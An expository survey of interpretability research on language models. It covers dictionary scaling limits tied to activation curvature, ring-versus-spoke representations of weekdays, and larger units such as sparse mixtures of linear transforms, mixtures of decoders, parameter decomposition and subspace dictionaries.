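If curves are hard to rebuild from straight directions, layers with more curved activations should benefit less from wider dictionaries. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it estimated an exponent for how fast reconstruction error falls as dictionary width grows. At its later peak, about five sixths of the way through the models, the exponent is roughly 0.15, so doubling the width there reduces the error by only about 10%.

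Zaher and colleagues compared this exponent with several measures of the shape of each layer's activations. In the 9B model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 81%. Extra width helped less in layers whose activations were more curved. Because curvature also changes with depth, they checked whether depth could predict the exponents as well, using blocks of neighboring layers left out of the fit. Curvature and dimension together predicted these exponents better than any formula they tested based on depth alone.

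Measures of a manifold's shape, such as intrinsic dimension and curvature, are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues varied these two independently across 150 artificial manifolds. They trained Top-k dictionaries of five widths with 32 active features. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as width increased, and curvature explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension 23%. The dictionaries reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

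Tiling helps explain both results. The features active at one point span a flat subspace, and a curved surface departs from it in proportion to the curvature and the square of the distance from that point. Smaller tiles reduce this departure, but halving their length in every direction requires 2^d times as many tiles on a d-dimensional manifold, or about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions.

The evidence from Gemma is less direct. At most layers, Zaher and colleagues had dictionaries of only two widths, and the wider ones had different amounts of training. They could estimate for only six layers how much error would remain at unlimited width. Their measures also describe all of a layer's activations together, so they can't show whether a dictionary has captured or diluted the manifold for any one concept.

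### Between one weekday and the next

The case for recovering whole manifolds depends on the points between the known ones representing something in the model. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues saw seven clusters around a circle, with nothing between them. But the phrases "very early" and "very late" moved a day's position slightly towards the previous or the next day, as if the circle represented continuous time.

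Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an activation around it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The later layers were also least sensitive to small changes around seven lines running outwards through the days, like the spokes of a wheel.

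If the ring represented time, the hour of day should determine where an activation falls between two days. In prompts that gave a time and a weekday, the time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway to that of a neighboring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the ring's plane that distinguishes early from late moved the prediction by one to two hours.

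Text that was uncertain between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between the spokes either. With "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near one of the two days' spokes and moved closer to the center as the odds became more even. In ordinary web text, the context shifted all seven days together but barely rotated them around the ring.

For weekdays, a dictionary with one feature per day may describe the model better than a continuous circle does. Bhalla and colleagues saw the output change smoothly when they moved activations from Wednesday to Thursday, but they did this at layer 19, much later than layer 2. Gupta and colleagues found that changes made close to the output, at layer 28, also looked smoother, because fewer layers remained to turn them into jumps.

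Gupta and colleagues also caution that part of the pattern of sensitivity comes from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, and that it isn't certain that low sensitivity marks the positions a model normally uses. Weekdays are naturally separate, and the team hasn't yet run these tests on a concept with real intermediate values, such as temperature or color.

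## Units larger than a single feature

Rotating a circle by an angle is one simple operation, but a transcoder can't represent it as one unit. Each feature writes along a single fixed direction, so a dictionary needs many features to cover the different starting points. Several groups have proposed larger units that might avoid this, including whole linear maps, pieces of the model's own weights, and planes or other subspaces of its activations.

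### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues replace an MLP layer with a *sparse mixture of linear transforms*. Like a transcoder, it takes in the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output:

f(x) = Σ_i φ(e_i · x − τ_i) U_i V_i x

Each i is one transform. The first factor is its gate, where φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, e_i is a reading direction and τ_i is a threshold. On most inputs the gate is zero. The matrix V_i reduces x to a short list of numbers, and U_i turns that list back into a full-length vector, so the transform's rank is at most the length of the list. A transcoder feature has the same kind of gate but multiplies it by a fixed vector, so its output always points the same way, while the direction of a transform's output can change with x.

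Training minimizes the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, either L1 or tanh, on each transform's

φ(e_i · x − τ_i) × ‖U_i V_i‖

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku by mixing ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32, so each rank had about the same share of the parameters.

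Such a unit could compute the last digit of 36 + 59. On a circle of period 10, the digit 6 sits at 216 degrees. Suppose one transform's gate is active when the second number ends in 9, and its matrix rotates the first number's point on the circle by 324 degrees, the angle of 9. The result is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of 5. The matrix rotates any point by the same angle, so the transform works for every first number. Ten such transforms, with one active at a time, could replace the hundred features for pairs of last digits.

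In principle, four are enough. Let p be the point for a, and let Q be a quarter turn, which sends (r, s) to (−s, r). The angle-addition formulas then become

point for a + b = cos(wb) p + sin(wb) Qp

One transform copies p, with a gate of cos(wb), and another applies the quarter turn, with a gate of sin(wb). Since a ReLU gate can't be negative, each transform needs a partner with the opposite sign. At most two of the four transforms are active at once. Multiplying the matrix's output by the gate gives the product of a term in a and a term in b. A transcoder feature only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so it can't compute that product.

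### Lower error with fewer active units

On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mixtures had much lower error than transcoders with the same L0 (here, the number of active transforms) and the same total number of parameters. The smallest mixtures beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, the largest of which had about 10 million features. The transcoders' error was leveling off as they grew, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning might explain this.

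Comparing at equal L0 favors the mixtures, because a transform of rank r has about as many parameters as r transcoder features. The average rank in the best allocation is about 83, so the mixtures used far more parameters on each token. The penalty also favors large units. A matrix that copies r perpendicular directions unchanged has a norm of only √r, while r separate transforms of norm 1 would have a total L1 penalty of r. Combining unrelated computations in one transform can therefore give a lower penalty than using separate transforms.

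In an 18-layer research model, the mixtures also matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at equal L0. Their match stayed fairly steady as size increased, while the transcoders' got worse. We would expect some advantage, since the number of active features limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, and a single active transform can contribute a rank in the hundreds. Addition is one of the researchers' main reasons for building larger units, but these measurements average over many inputs and don't establish that any transform in Claude rotates numbers.

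### What a transform does

Lindsey and colleagues found it about as easy to describe when a transform is active as when a feature is. One high-rank transform was active on periods and another on Spanish text. Describing what a transform does is harder, because it only converts one representation into another. A researcher needs a second dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, to describe its inputs and outputs.

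Suppose an autoencoder feature before the layer writes along d, and one after the layer reads along e′. The strength of their connection through transform i is

e′ · (U_i V_i d)

Ranking pairs of features by this number gave results that were hard to interpret, presumably because many pairs have a large value by accident, as with transcoders. Attribution graphs worked better, but they are more unwieldy than transcoder graphs because each edge between two autoencoder features carries a list of the transforms it passes through.

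Some transforms in the graphs performed computations researchers could interpret, but many edges passed through transforms that respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the transform added little to the explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that a concept too rare to have its own feature in an autoencoder may still result from applying a common transform to a common feature. Part of the autoencoder's unexplained error could then be a sum of such feature-transform pairs, though they have not yet tried to break the error down this way.

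### A Mixture of Decoders

Low-rank matrices keep the number of parameters manageable. For one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 86,000 independent full-rank matrices would need 2.16 trillion parameters. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full rank but shares parameters between the matrices, which reduces the total to 604 million.

Their *Mixture of Decoders* computes two things from the input x. One is a dense hidden layer z, with as many units as the original MLP. The other is a list of gates, of which only the k largest are nonzero. Each nonzero gate a_n activates one *expert*, a matrix W_n that acts on z:

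y = a_1 W_1 z + a_2 W_2 z + …, with W_n = diag(c_n) D

All experts share the matrix D. The vector c_n belongs to one expert and multiplies each entry of Dz by its own number. If none of these numbers is zero, the multiplication is reversible, so W_n has the same rank as D. The sum simplifies to an entry-by-entry product:

y = (a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + …) × (Dz)

For example, if Dz is (2, 1, −3) and the active experts' vectors add up to (1.2, 1.5, 0.7), the output y is (2.4, 1.5, −2.1). Training minimizes the squared difference between y and the original layer's output, divided by the output's size.

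In four models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, replacing an MLP layer with experts raised the prediction loss less than replacing it with transcoders or skip transcoders, however many units were active. With few active units, the experts' squared error was up to ten times lower than the transcoders'. Single experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting things like the topic of a news article.

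Low error is weaker evidence for this design than for a transcoder. With one expert and a constant gate, the mixture would be an ordinary MLP of the original size, which could copy the layer perfectly without dividing it into parts. The trained mixtures may partly do this, since by default they learned a shared expert that applies a common transformation to all tokens. Varying k during training prevented the shared expert from forming, with little loss of accuracy. On the Llama model, giving the hidden layer the original's gated design reduced the error almost tenfold compared with a plain hidden layer. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the dense part, which no one has made easier to interpret.

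This also limits what an expert could explain about addition. Multiplying each entry of a vector by its own number can stretch or flip a plane, but it can't rotate a circle by 36 degrees within its plane, so the dense hidden layer would have to do the rotation. Oldfield and colleagues tested their experts on topics, languages, sentiment and occupations, not on arithmetic or a known curve.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles than full-rank ones, but they haven't compared the two designs. Oldfield and colleagues tested experts of limited rank in a related design and found that accuracy dropped noticeably as the rank fell, but remained far better than with transcoders.

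Ordinary MLP layers may already work roughly like mixtures of experts. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, found that layers with a few active experts can approximate the MLP layers of pretrained models well. The approximation worked on the models' real activations but not on random Gaussian inputs, so it depends on structure in the activations.

### Dividing the model's own weights

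Transcoders and mixtures put new parameters in place of the model's own. *Parameter decomposition* instead writes the existing weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. It has three losses:

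- The components must add up to the original weights.
- On each input, the k components with the largest estimated effect must reproduce the model's output.
- Each component should have low rank and span few layers.

Braun and colleagues argue that requiring the components to add up to the network's original weights prevents feature splitting. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. A transcoder can keep lowering its loss by adding narrower features, but a single component already describes the matrix exactly, so adding more components doesn't help.

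The method was tested on small networks with known mechanisms. One network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of its inputs, and the method found a component for almost every function, even when the neurons were spread over two layers. It was also tested on a hand-built network that computes a trigonometric function, the closest any of these weight-based studies comes to a test on a circle. However, each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on settings such as k.

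Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, or *subcomponents*:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads along one direction and writes along another, so it is no larger than a transcoder feature, but several that work together can form a larger component. Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* g, a number from 0 to 1, on the current input. During training, the procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and the model's output should stay the same. Subcomponents with g = 0 must therefore be removable in any combination, wholly or in part. A penalty pushes g towards zero.

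This requirement rules out the kind of tiling that a transcoder might learn. Suppose a matrix leaves every point in a plane unchanged, and three pieces each copy the part of the input along one direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart. For a point along the first direction, the first piece alone gives the correct output. If the other two are also on, the output is 1.5 times the correct length, so those two can't both count as unimportant.

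Bushnaq and colleagues inserted such a matrix into a toy network that stores five inputs in two dimensions. They allowed 20 subcomponents for the matrix, but training used only two, the minimum for a plane. By the same argument, a matrix that turns a circle through a fixed angle should need only two subcomponents, however many points on the circle matter.

### From toy networks to a language model

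*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition's training procedure uses random ablations and also searches for the combinations of ablations that damage the output most. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. It used about 10,000, and an average of 205 were important on each token.

When the number of available subcomponents varied over an eightfold range, the number in use, counted with a different threshold, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary width. This is the strongest evidence so far that a method can find a number of units that doesn't depend on how many the analyst allows, although penalty settings still affect what counts as a unit.

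The reconstruction is less impressive. The table shows the prediction loss with different sets of subcomponents turned on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents turned on | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
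| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

With all four MLP layers replaced, the subcomponents did better than transcoders at equal sparsity. Much of this advantage came from training on the model's final output, and it disappeared when the transcoders received comparable training. The transcoders then did worse on objectives they weren't trained for, while the subcomponents held up better.

A small circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and a circuit of six subcomponents raises this to 0.895. One path in the circuit carries the fact that the princess is female to the next token, and the other responds to "lost" and promotes pronouns. But turning on the most damaging combination of other subcomponents as well lowers the probability to below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 subcomponents, chosen to withstand such tests, keeps it at 0.443. The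 small circuit is enough to produce the answer, but it leaves out most of what the model does to suppress other answers.

Even the full decomposition isn't robust to a thorough search for damaging ablations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Some supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter in combination. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can also exploit harmless interference between parts of the model, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

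Since the units are weights, researchers can edit them directly. They made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face by changing the writing direction of one subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than this manual edit, but fine-tuning on ten examples had more side effects on ordinary text.

The study's main examples involve attention patterns, pronouns, brackets and emoticons, not sums or character counts. Llama's 28 addition neurons multiply two readings, a step that happens between the weight matrices. A decomposition could therefore group the neurons' reading and writing directions into a few components without explaining the multiplication. The researchers acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them.

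### Dictionaries of subspaces

Transforms and weight components describe computation. The equivalent for representations is a dictionary whose units are subspaces. A simple version puts a sparse autoencoder's directions into pairs, allows negative activations, and penalizes the length of each pair's contribution:

λ (√(z_1² + z_2²) + √(z_3² + z_4²) + …)

If the directions in the first pair are perpendicular and lie in the plane of a circle of radius 1, the sum in brackets is 1 at every point on the circle. A single pair already gives the lowest possible total, so this penalty, unlike an ordinary L1 penalty, doesn't reward adding ever more directions on the circle. The two activations also give the position on the circle as an angle, which no single feature does.

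Larger units can combine unrelated concepts. If two such concepts often occur together, one shared pair of features incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate pairs. The same incentive produces combined features such as "red triangle" in an ordinary dictionary. The analyst also has to choose the size of the groups, and a pair is too small for a curve like the one that represents character count in Claude, which needs about six dimensions.

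A unit can also be a quadratic function of the activation, as in the bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025. A quadratic function can describe a whole curve without dividing it. For example, if r and s are an activation's coordinates in a plane, r² + s² equals 1 everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around the origin and nowhere else in that plane.

Bhalla and colleagues note that many sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well. Learning the subspace itself might therefore also reduce the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds.

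Dictionaries with groups of directions recovered known curves in Fel and colleagues' artificial test. Real activations are harder because no one knows in advance which subspaces a model uses. Bhalla and colleagues caution that it is still unknown whether the curved shapes in language models are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.
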